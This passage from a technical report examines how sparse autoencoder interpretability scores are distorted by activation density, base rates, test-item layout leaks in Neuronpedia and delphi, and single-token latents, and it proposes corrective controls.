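They also say a paper should report the name, size and domain of the corpus; the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them; the number of independent draws; the name and version of the explainer; and at least one measure of stability. The evidence on coverage and precision justifies adding the length of the stretches of text, the numbers of latents sampled and scored, and the number of test passages per latent.

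## Accounting for how often a feature fires

Rarely active latents tend to score higher than frequently active ones. Part of the difference is real, because rarely active latents often respond to something narrower and easier to describe. But rare activations also make the test easier, so a sparser SAE can have a higher average score without having more meaningful latents.

### Activation density in practice

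In an SAE with 262,144 latents, 32 of which are active on each token, the average activation density is 32/262,144, or about 0.00012. A random passage of 32 tokens therefore has at most a 0.4% chance of activating a latent with this density. If the latent always fires in runs of eight tokens, the chance drops to about 0.06%, because the same number of activations falls in fewer passages.

SAEs for the same model can differ greatly in how often their latents fire. Paulo and colleagues scored Gemma 2 9B SAEs of two sizes. Depending on the layer, the SAEs with 131,000 latents have an L0 of 30 to 66, and those with 16,000 have an L0 of 32 to 69. Although the L0s are similar, the average latent in the smaller SAEs is active about seven times as often.

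The densities of individual latents can also differ widely from the average. Suppose 100 of the 262,144 latents are active on 20% of tokens. They then account for 20 of the 32 active latents on a typical token, and the average density of the others is only 0.00005. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that penalizing L0 in training controls only the average density, so a few latents can become very dense if the others fire less often.

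### Why rare activations make the test easier

Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so the random non-activating passages in a detection test rarely contain the token a latent responds to. The test then can't show whether the latent responds to that token everywhere or only in certain contexts.

Suppose that 5 passages in 1,000 contain "stop", but only one of them activates the latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" fits every activating passage and only 0.4% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.998. Yet four out of five passages that fit the description don't activate the latent. If the description is tested against 100 random non-activating passages, there is a 67% chance that none contains "stop" and the description gets a perfect score. Only non-activating passages that resemble the activating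 ones would reliably expose the error.

Dense latents have the opposite problem. A latent active on a random 10% of tokens would be active at least once in 97% of 32-token passages. The few passages left as negatives would look much like the positives, so detection would be hard even with an accurate description of the active tokens.

### Base rates

Balanced accuracy gives activating and non-activating passages equal weight, however rare the activating ones are in real text. If a description catches a share $R$ of activating passages and wrongly accepts a share $F$ of the others, and a share $\pi$ of all passages activate the latent, then the precision is

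$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

With $R = 0.9$ and $F = 0.05$, balanced accuracy is 0.925 at any base rate, but precision is not:

| Passages that activate the latent | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.925 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.925 | 67% |
| 1 in 250 | 0.925 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.925 | 1.8% |

If the feature fires on 1 in 1,000 passages, the description correctly matches 90 out of every 100,000 passages and wrongly matches about 5,000. Switching to AUROC doesn't help, because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

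A typical test is also too small to show that precision is high. At this rate, $F$ would have to be below 0.09% for half of the accepted passages to be real activations. If the scorer makes no mistakes on 100 negatives, the evaluator can only rule out values of $F$ above about 3%, and at 3% the precision would be 2.9%. Ruling out values above 0.09% would take about 3,300 negatives without a mistake.

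Low precision matters a great deal when a description is used to predict which texts will activate a latent, but less when the evaluator only wants to know which of two descriptions of the same latent is better. Reporting $R$, $F$ and the latent's density separately can serve both purposes.

### Scores against sparsity and width

The best evidence on how much sparsity itself affects scores comes from Paulo and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with ordinary neurons. They made the neurons sparse by counting only the 32 or 256 most active on each token. Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so we can calculate approximate densities. The scores are medians.

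| Units in Gemma 2 9B | Average density | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 131,000 latents | 0.0003 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.002 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons, top 32 | 0.002 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Neurons, top 256 | 0.018 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.0004 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Sparsity raises scores slightly, but it doesn't produce high scores by itself. Making the neurons eight times sparser raised their scores by 0.02 to 0.03. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same change added 0.01 to the fuzzing score and nothing to the detection score. The smaller SAE scored 0.11 higher than neurons of about the same density, and the SAE with random weights scored close to chance despite being as sparse as the larger trained one.

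The larger SAE scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the smaller one, but the medians can't show why. Its latents may be more specific, their rarer activations may have made the test easier, or more of its rare latents may have dropped out before scoring.

Within a single SAE, Smith and colleagues found that scores fell as density rose, at every level of sparsity they tried. They argue that the usual average is misleading because it gives a latent active on a fifth of all tokens the same weight as one that is almost never active. Their extreme example is an SAE in which most latents each detect one pair of adjacent tokens, while a small group of dense, uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by density:

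$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i d_i s_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the density of latent $i$ and $s_i$ is its score. In the earlier example with 100 very dense latents, suppose these score 0.5 and all the others 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.80 and the weighted average is 0.61. The weighted average describes the latents a reader would find active on a typical token, which is often what people want to know when they ask whether an SAE is interpretable.

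### A sparse model against a dense one

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built sparsity into the language model itself, training small models on simple children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and allows only 8 to be active on each token, for an average density of about 0.001. GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons and then classified ten activating and ten non-activating examples for each. Its average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model, 0.605 for a dense model that predicts text equally well, and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons.

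These gaps are much larger than the sampling error, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The number of neurons can't explain them either, because the comparison is at equal width. Korznikov and colleagues credit sparsity, but sparsity could have made the neurons more specialised, the test easier, or both.

In Paulo and colleagues' results, units that were seven or eight times sparser scored at most 0.04 higher, which allows a rough estimate of the effect of density. Assuming the dense model's neurons are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, the sparse model's neurons are 100 to 500 times sparser, equivalent to two to three successive reductions of that size. Density would then account for up to about 0.1 of the sparse model's advantage, which is 0.20 at equal width and 0.26 at equal prediction loss. At least half of the advantage would come from neurons specialising during training.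 This could underestimate the effect of density, which may be larger for very dense neurons, whose non-activating passages are scarce.

A better test would be to rescore the dense model of equal width, counting only its 8 most active neurons per token. Both models would then have the same width and average density, and the remaining gap would be due to training. The paper doesn't include this control.

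Korznikov and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't depend on random negatives. For 15 of 16 prompts, a set of at most 50 neurons was enough to recover 95% of the model's probability for the expected next word, with a median of 12. This supports the claim that individual neurons have identifiable functions, although they report no such figures for a dense model.

### Very dense latents

Latents active on more than 10% of tokens, called dense latents, usually score badly. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents are artifacts of SAE training. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared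 as before. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations rather than an accident of SAE training.

Sun and colleagues also identified what some of them do, and their findings help explain the low scores:

- Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. An explainer that sees only 32-token excerpts often can't see where the text began.
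- Some affect how confident the model is in its next prediction, which has no obvious connection to the words in the passage.
- In one late layer, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some seem to track whichever topic is currently active. One pair of latents separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

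The last group is a particular problem for the scoring pipeline, which relies on one description fitting every passage. Sun and colleagues tested these latents by artificially activating them and having a language model judge which of the two topics the generated text was closer to. For the most responsive pairs, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples of each topic came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

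A low score for a dense latent can mean that the latent has a real function that a description of its activating passages can't capture, though it doesn't always mean this. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

Removing dense latents may improve scores without making the latents easier to interpret. Smith and colleagues added a training penalty that grows with the square of a latent's density. The penalty eliminated most of the very dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse, and the density-weighted score tended to improve. But they warn that the penalty may split each dense latent into several sparser ones that are just as hard to interpret.

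### Rare and dead latents

The other end of the range includes dead latents, which never activate, and latents that activate too rarely to be scored. The minimum number of activations required for scoring varies widely between studies. When Paulo and colleagues tested latents' effects on the model's output, they required 200 activations in 10 million tokens, a density of 0.00002. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which scores components of a model's weights, requires only 5 examples from 3.28 million tokens, a density of about 0.0000015.

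The share of latents missing from an average score can be large. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with up to 64 latents active at a time. The share of latents that were active at least once in their data fell from 76% at a width of 16,384 to 52% at 65,536. They trained on just 10 million tokens, so SAEs with longer training may have fewer dead latents. Still, an average score for their wider SAE would describe only about half of its latents.

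### Sensitivity

A latent's sensitivity is the share of texts fitting its pattern that activate it. A latent for watermelons that misses half of all watermelon mentions has a sensitivity of 0.5. The usual scores largely fail to capture low sensitivity, because the missed mentions are too rare to turn up among random negatives. In the base-rate formula, low sensitivity gives even a natural, accurate-looking description low precision.

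Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured feature sensitivity without descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating texts for each latent, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. To check whether failures were due to the latent rather than the generated texts, they had people compare 62 texts that failed to activate it with real activating ones, without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts.

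In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The share in the whole SAE could be different, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled, excluding rare latents and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples.

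Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for differences in density. Wider SAEs can therefore have higher interpretability scores but less reliable latents.

Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity with paraphrases instead and found a different pattern. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three limits on the number of active latents. Raising the limit from 32 to 64 and then 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.591 and then 0.497, while width made almost no difference. They attribute this to the SAEs keeping only the highest-ranked latents, which means a small change in wording can push a latent near the cut-off out of the active set. Latents closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94% of cases, compared with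 0.6% for those furthest from it.

The effect of L0 on sensitivity is still unsettled. Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. The type of SAE probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Tian and colleagues saw the same general trend across several designs, including ones that keep only the top latents. The measurements differ more, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors over each text before applying the SAE and defined "rare" as active on 0.5% to 5% of vectors. That is at least 40 times the average density in the example with 262,144 latents, so their result may not apply to latents that are rare by the usual standard.

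### Matching latents by density

The simplest way to keep density from distorting a comparison is to sort latents into density bins and compare scores within each bin. In this invented example, SAE B is better in both bins but has a lower overall average, because most of its latents are in the harder bin:

| | Rare latents | Frequent latents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.80 (80% of latents) | 0.60 (20%) | 0.76 |
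| SAE B | 0.82 (20% of latents) | 0.62 (80%) | 0.66 |

To get a single number, the evaluator can weight the bins equally for both SAEs:

$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\,(\bar{s}_{A,b} - \bar{s}_{B,b})$$

where $\bar{s}_{A,b}$ and $\bar{s}_{B,b}$ are the average scores in bin $b$ and the weights $w_b$ add up to 1. Here $\Delta$ is −0.02 whatever the weights. Tian and colleagues used a version of this method, reweighting the latents in each SAE to match the average density distribution across all their SAEs.

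The bins need to cover the densities where the latents are. *Weights Read and Write Features* uses a band from 0.00005 to 0.001 when measuring how much its components overlap. That band would include the average latent of the 131,000-latent Gemma SAEs but not that of the 16,000-latent ones. Two SAEs' scores can be compared at a given density only if both SAEs have latents in that bin.

Matching latents at a single firing frequency can also hide a real difference. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies SAEs for a model that predicts protein structures, first compared the most and least stable latents at matched frequencies and found no difference in interpretability. But the matched latents all fired so often that almost none were interpretable. The researchers then sampled 50 latents from each of three lower frequency bins.

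Estimating a difference in scores to within 0.05 takes about 80 latents per bin from each SAE. This assumes that scores within a bin have a standard deviation of 0.16, roughly that of Paulo and colleagues' detection scores overall.

The unadjusted averages are still worth reporting, because matching by density can remove part of a method's real effect along with the advantage of an easier test. This happens when a method works by making units sparser and more specialised, as the Sparse Transformer is meant to.

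## Building the test items

After choosing a corpus and a set of latents, the evaluator must decide which passages represent each latent, how many of them activate it, and which tokens to mark. Each of these choices can raise a score without improving the description. In some published test sets, a simple rule that ignores the description scores higher than the language models do.

### Strong and weak activations

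Many evaluators write descriptions from the passages that activate a latent most strongly, then test them on similar passages. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the explainer's examples: only the strongest activations, a random sample of all activating passages, or equal numbers from each tenth (decile) of the activating passages ranked by strength. They tested every description on ten activating passages from each decile and 100 non-activating ones. These are the median scores:

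| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The gaps are small partly because two effects offset each other. Descriptions written from the strongest activations were better at rejecting non-activating passages, but they missed more of the weakly activating ones. Accuracy fell as activations weakened for all three methods, and it fell most for these descriptions. A test on strong activations alone would therefore overrate them.

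Suppose a description identifies 95% of the passages in the strongest decile, and this share falls steadily to 55% in the weakest. If it also rejects 90% of non-activating passages, its balanced accuracy is 0.925 on the strongest decile but 0.825 across all ten deciles.

Examples from the whole activation range don't always produce a better description. For one latent, the strongest activations produced a description about buffers that separate or protect things. A sample from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the new description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest activations produced a clear description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Given random examples, the explainer missed this pattern and described prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54.

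Low accuracy on weak activations can also reflect a problem with the latent. EleutherAI observed that weak activations tend to be less related to the property a latent seems to represent, especially in smaller SAEs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with transcoders, which are similar networks trained to predict a model component's output from its input. As activations weakened, accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders than for SAEs, so a test on the strongest activations alone would probably have understated the transcoders' advantage.

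Human evaluations often have the same gap. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), crowdsourced studies typically test descriptions only on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which makes their results unreliable.

In simulation tests, the usual mix of strongly activating and random passages makes high and low activations easy to tell apart. When Cunningham and colleagues rescored their SAE latents on random passages alone, the scores were much lower, as OpenAI had also found for neurons. The latents still scored higher than neurons and the other baselines, especially in the early layers, so their advantage did not come from the strongly activating passages.

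Cunningham and colleagues argue that a small random sample understates how well a description works, because it is likely to miss the few strong activations that account for most of a latent's variance. A latent active on four tokens in ten thousand would be active on an average of about 0.26 tokens in a random sample of 640. They required some variation in each random passage, but most of it would have been weak. They also think the random test understates the advantage of SAE latents over the baselines, because SAE latents are active on fewer tokens in each passage. The mixed and random-only scores are therefore best read together, and a larger random sample would help more than choosing between them.

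### The mix of positive and negative items

SAEBench uses four activating and ten random passages, so always answering "inactive" gives an accuracy of about 0.71. A score of 0.85 is less than halfway from this baseline to a perfect score. A description that matches only two of the four activating passages and none of the random ones would score 0.86, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.75.

The four activating passages are also skewed towards strong activations. Karvonen and colleagues take two from the strongest activations and sample the other two with probability proportional to activation strength. A description that fits only the strongest activations can therefore score well.

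It also matters whether the scorer is told how many active passages to expect. A scorer told to find four can rank the passages and pick the top four without deciding how strictly to apply a vague description. Picking four at random would give an expected accuracy of 0.59, lower than always answering "inactive". The SAEBench paper doesn't print the scorer's prompt, so anyone running the benchmark should check the code to see whether the prompt gives away the number, either directly or through a sample answer. Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer in their fuzzing prompt that all, none or some of the examples may be correct.

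### Random negatives and near misses

Random non-activating passages rarely expose a description that is too broad. A stricter test uses near misses, passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent.

For the latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" can get a balanced accuracy of 1 if none of the negatives contain "stop". If half of them do, it gets 0.75, and if all of them do, it gets 0.5. Scores from tests with different negatives are therefore not comparable. Reporting separate false positive rates for random negatives and near misses avoids this problem.

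An evaluator can find near misses by searching the corpus for passages that contain a latent's usual tokens but don't activate it. EleutherAI also tried using passages that activate latents with similar decoder directions. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of descriptions failed to distinguish such neighbours. But neighbouring latents are sometimes active together, which EleutherAI's method didn't fully account for, so the evaluator needs to check that the latent being tested is inactive on each of these passages.

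EleutherAI also suggested editing activating passages, for example by replacing the active token with a synonym that doesn't activate the latent, or by using a language model to rewrite the surrounding context. Getting a language model to write near misses from scratch is harder, because models are not good at writing text that almost contains a concept.

Where the wrong marks go also matters in fuzzing. EleutherAI's first version put them on inactive tokens in activating passages, so the scorer had to pay attention to the marks, and it failed badly. Other versions put them in non-activating passages, which a scorer can often reject by topic alone. This placement makes fuzzing more like detection. It also helps explain why the latent for web addresses scored so much higher in fuzzing than in simulation, since the fuzzing scorer saw either marked links or marked text that wasn't a link.

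### Answering from the layout alone

Chen tested whether the layout of the items reveals the answers. An explanation-free rule can use the positions and number of marks, or the order of the passages, but not the description or the text. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs with descriptions and scores of their latents. Chen took 500 random latents from an SAE on GPT-2 Small, with 1,001 stored fuzzing tests by language-model scorers.

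Each test had twenty activating passages and five non-activating ones. Most passages were 17 tokens long. The software cut each activating passage around its strongest activation, and in 91.3% of them it was on the centre token. The correct marks therefore almost always included the centre token, while the marks in non-activating passages almost never did. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token had a mark gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

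The number of marks also revealed which passages were activating. In Chen's reconstruction, non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating passages had 1.9, although Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page says that non-activating passages have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as activating ones. In activating passages, the software marked only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, but it based the number of marks in non-activating passages on the average number of all active tokens, including those below that threshold. A rule that used only the difference in the number of marks scored 0.969.

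The same kind of problem appeared in other pipelines. The table shows balanced accuracy:

| Fuzzing items | Centre or fixed-position rule | Mark-count rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current software | 0.978 | 0.944 | not tested |

The Gemma passages were 127 tokens long and the peak could be anywhere in them, so the centre rule was barely better than chance. The number of marks still revealed the answer. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, no longer centres the peak by default. However, it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating passage, and only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so answering "yes" when that token is unmarked is almost always right.

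Chen found two other problems in delphi. A setting called "center_examples" does the opposite of what its name suggests. The software also resets its random seed between drawing the explainer's examples and drawing the test examples, so 10 of each latent's 50 test examples were also among the explainer's examples. Comparing the two sets would catch this overlap.

SAEBench's passages are also centred, with 180 of 200 peaks on the middle token. But its scorer receives them unmarked, so rules based on marks can't exploit the centring.

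### The most a rule can score from marks

A simple bound shows how much any rule based on marks can achieve. Let $S$ be the information the rule uses, such as the number of marks, and let $p_+(S)$ and $p_-(S)$ be the shares of positive and negative items with each value of $S$. If the rule answers "yes" with probability $g(S)$, its balanced accuracy is

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sum_S g(S)\,[p_+(S)-p_-(S)]\right)$$

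The sum is largest if the rule always answers "yes" when $S$ is more common among positives and "no" otherwise. It then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which gives the bound:

$$\text{BA} \le \frac{1}{2}(1+\text{TV}), \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_S |p_+(S)-p_-(S)|$$

TV is 0 if the marks have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. In delphi, the 25th token has a mark in 100% of negatives and 4.3% of positives, so TV is 0.957 and the bound is about 0.98, which Chen's rule reaches. If TV is 0, every rule that uses only $S$ has an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5.

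An evaluator can compute this bound before paying for any calls to a language model. In a small test, items can differ in their marks by chance, which makes TV look larger than it is. Pooling the items for many latents reduces this problem.

### Simulation within and between passages

Simulation has a similar weakness, because a scorer can earn credit just for knowing which passages activate the unit most. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL neurons list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 everywhere else. Across 400 neurons, these predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

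The result shows that a score of 0.160 is possible on these data without identifying any active tokens. It is not evidence that GPT-4 used the order of the passages, because GPT-4 did not have access to that order.

Splitting the correlation into two parts makes this visible. Each real activation $a_{st}$, for token $t$ in passage $s$, is the passage's mean plus the token's deviation from it:

$$a_{st} = \bar{a}_s + (a_{st}-\bar{a}_s)$$

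The same is true of the predictions. Deviations add up to zero within each passage, so their products with the passage means cancel out. The covariance is then the sum of a within-passage part and a between-passage part, and so is each variance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\;r_w + \eta\,\hat{\eta}\;r_b$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between real and predicted deviations, and $r_b$ is the correlation between real and predicted passage means, weighted by passage length. The share of variance between passages is $\eta^2$ for the real activations and $\hat{\eta}^2$ for the predictions.

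A rule that predicts the same value for every token in a passage has $\hat{\eta}=1$, so the first term disappears and the rule's score can't exceed $\eta$. The score reaches $\eta$ if the rule predicts each passage's true mean. On OpenAI's data, the average $\eta$ was 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

This effect is larger for units that are active on many tokens of a passage. Suppose half the passages are inactive throughout, and a share $f$ of tokens in the other half are active at equal strength. Then

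$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{f}{2-f}}$$

If one token in 64 is active, $\eta$ is 0.09, and if a quarter are active, it is 0.38. This may be why Chen found a lower average $\eta$, 0.166, for SAE latents in a separate set of passages.

The split can also change how scorers compare. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197 on OpenAI's data, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but 0.027 of this lead came from differences between passages. Jev had no detectable lead in rank correlation, which gives less weight to the strongest activations.

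### What the layout rules do and don't show

Some of the fuzzing results depend on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia stores the passages and the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess about the random seed would change only the positions of the marks in non-activating passages. If these positions were uniformly random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on just over half of the tests, a difference that could be due to chance. The mark-count rule doesn't use positions, so it is the stronger evidence.

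The stored data are also narrow. Almost all of them come from one SAE on GPT-2 Small, and the Gemma results cover only 12 latents and 27 tests.

There is little sign that the language models used the centre mark. Chen looked at the few items in the first 50 latents where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Three scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of 11 activating passages with no mark on the centre, and all three rejected the five non-activating passages that had one. The scorers' accuracy was no higher on latents where the centre rule worked better, but it was somewhat higher where the mark-count rule worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. Scorers may have used the number of marks, or latents with sharp, isolated activations may be easier to describe.

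A scorer trained on such data provides the strongest evidence that layout can matter in practice. Chen trained a small network with descriptions to predict active tokens in the Neuronpedia passages, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On text without centred peaks, the network trained with descriptions scored only 0.193. A scorer trained on past test items has more opportunity to learn such patterns than a general-purpose language model, which never sees the right answers during scoring.

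Chen didn't find that the layout changed which latents scored best. Across 49 latents, Jev's simulation scores on the Neuronpedia passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on ordinary text without centred peaks, and 0.51 with the centre rule's scores. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the Neuronpedia passages to 0.331 on the ordinary text. But the ordinary passages were also longer and included a larger share of random text, so the layout may explain only part of the fall.

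This test could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen ran it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected a problem only when the layout's weight was about 0.6 or more. Another test, of whether the layout changes which of several descriptions scores best, was inconclusive because two halves of the same data disagreed about as often as the two sets did.

Existing rankings of latents may therefore be sound, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 on the Neuronpedia items does not by itself show that a description is good.

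### Repairing the items

Cutting each passage so that the peak activation falls at a random position removes the centre cue. Chen did this with 64-token passages of web text, using five activating and five random passages for almost every latent. Predictions that placed activity on the centre token then had a correlation of 0.003 with the real activations, compared with 0.732 on the Neuronpedia passages. The best single position for all latents, chosen after seeing the activations, gave a correlation of 0.015.

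Chen first chose the peak's position only from those that fitted the source text, which left too many peaks near the ends of the passages. Joining several centred passages together didn't work either, because the peaks were still at the centre of each piece.

The SAE also needs the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text. Without it, the first real token's activation vector was about 29 times as large as usual, and that token received most of the SAE's activation. When Chen recomputed the Neuronpedia activations, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.08 without the special token and 0.98 with it.

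For fuzzing, each negative can copy the marks of a randomly chosen positive item for the same latent, with passages of equal length. This makes the two distributions of marks identical, so the bound is 0.5 for every rule that uses only the marks. If the two groups are the same size, copying each positive's marks to exactly one negative makes the distributions match exactly within the test. Chen derived this method but didn't build or score such items. The copied marks could still look odd, for example by covering half a word, and a scorer that reads the text might notice.

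For simulation, the within-passage correlation $r_w$ is worth reporting alongside the usual score. On the repaired passages, Jev's score of 0.331 consisted of 0.285 from within passages and 0.045 from between them (the difference is due to rounding), so most of the score came from finding the right tokens.

A shuffled-description control tests whether the scorer uses the description. The evaluator gives each latent another latent's description and repeats the test on the same items. On the repaired passages, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 0.194 to 0.019. If the score stays well above chance after shuffling, the scorer is getting answers from the layout, or the descriptions are so general that they fit many latents. Swapping descriptions only between similar latents makes the control stricter, because it tests whether a description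 fits its own latent better than it fits a similar one.

Shuffling can overstate how much a description contributes, because a wrong description can mislead the scorer. Chen's trained network kept only 31% of its score when the descriptions were shuffled, yet the version trained without descriptions reached 83%. Similarly, a language model might reject every item when the description is irrelevant. Its balanced accuracy would then be 0.5, even if it would use the marks to decide doubtful cases. Chen therefore treats a score as evidence for a description only if the score beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and falls to that rule's level or below when the descriptions are shuffled. The evaluator should choose the rules in advance, because the best of many rules will look good on a small test by chance.

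## Detecting features that only track one token

Chen's layout rules get high scores without using the text's content. A rule that uses only one token at a time can also score well on a single-token latent, which is active on one token, or very few, regardless of context. Such latents are common in some SAEs, and their descriptions often obscure how simple they are.

### Why these latents score so well

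If the marked token in every example is "vegetables", the explainer can easily describe the feature, and the scorer can test the description by looking for the word. In fuzzing, the correct marks are always on "vegetables" and the wrong ones almost never are. In detection, few random passages contain the word. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) list a latent like this with a fuzzing AUROC of 0.96, and one for the ampersand with 1.00. They also found that latents active on fewer different tokens tended to score higher, though less clearly in trained models than in random ones.

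A high score for a feature that only tracks one token may be weak evidence about what the model computes, because the token is already in the input, where a text search could find it. Each token enters the model as a fixed vector, called its embedding, and traces of this vector can remain in the residual stream many layers later. An SAE latent for "vegetables" may only have recovered that word's embedding.

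### Descriptions that hide the token

Heap and colleagues printed random samples of latents with their descriptions and some of their most strongly activating passages. The ones below come from versions of Pythia-6.9B with partly or entirely random weights:

| Active token | Where it appears | Description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| "trainers" | tennis coaches, simulation equipment, running shoes | people who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
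| "Stark" | Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | individuals or entities with authority over something |
| "lat" | latimes, superlativeness, Dovlatov | nouns or adjectives for places, people, time and concepts |
| "hand" | mostly "on the other hand" | body parts or objects held in the hand |

The latent is also active on shoes, and it came from a model that had not yet been trained on any text. A reader who saw only the first description might wrongly conclude that the model has a concept of coaching.

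The "hand" latent has a fuzzing AUROC of 0.92, although "on the other hand" has nothing to do with body parts. The scorer probably accepted the marked word because a hand is a body part, and random wrong marks rarely fall on such words. A description can therefore be wrong about the meaning and still identify the right token. Another latent also scores 0.92 with a description that lists core, literature, meals and fog, and suggests that they represent "central or fundamental aspects", among other things.

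Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, checked how often Neuronpedia descriptions of single-token latents name the token. Of the 364 latents in GPT-2 Small that met their definition of single-token, 64% had a description containing the token. For the rest, a reader would have to look at the active tokens to notice that the latent tracks only one.

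### When fuzzing and detection disagree

Paulo and colleagues note that descriptions that name the right tokens but not the right contexts can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Suppose a latent is active on "the" only before the names of rivers, and the explainer writes "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, a scorer using this description would accept nearly all the correct marks and reject nearly all the wrong ones. In detection, the description also fits most non-activating passages, because most passages contain "the".

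The size of the gap depends on how common the token is. If it makes up a share $q$ of all tokens and occurs independently at each position, a scorer that looks for it in passages of $L$ tokens will have a balanced accuracy of about

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-q)^L\right)$$

For 32-token passages, this gives 0.60 for a token that makes up 5% of text, 0.86 for one that makes up 1%, and 0.998 for one that makes up 0.01%. A large gap between fuzzing and detection scores therefore suggests that a latent may be tracking a common token. A latent for "trainers" scores well on both tests, so this comparison won't identify it.

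### How common they are

Estimates of how many latents track a single token range from almost none to nearly half, depending on the definition. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2024) gave GPT-2 Small each token in its vocabulary on its own and recorded which latents activated in a public SAE for layer 8. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They also checked the first 21 latents by hand. Nine responded to one word or word fragment, such as "told", "example" or "Pier", and four responded to a small set of words, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

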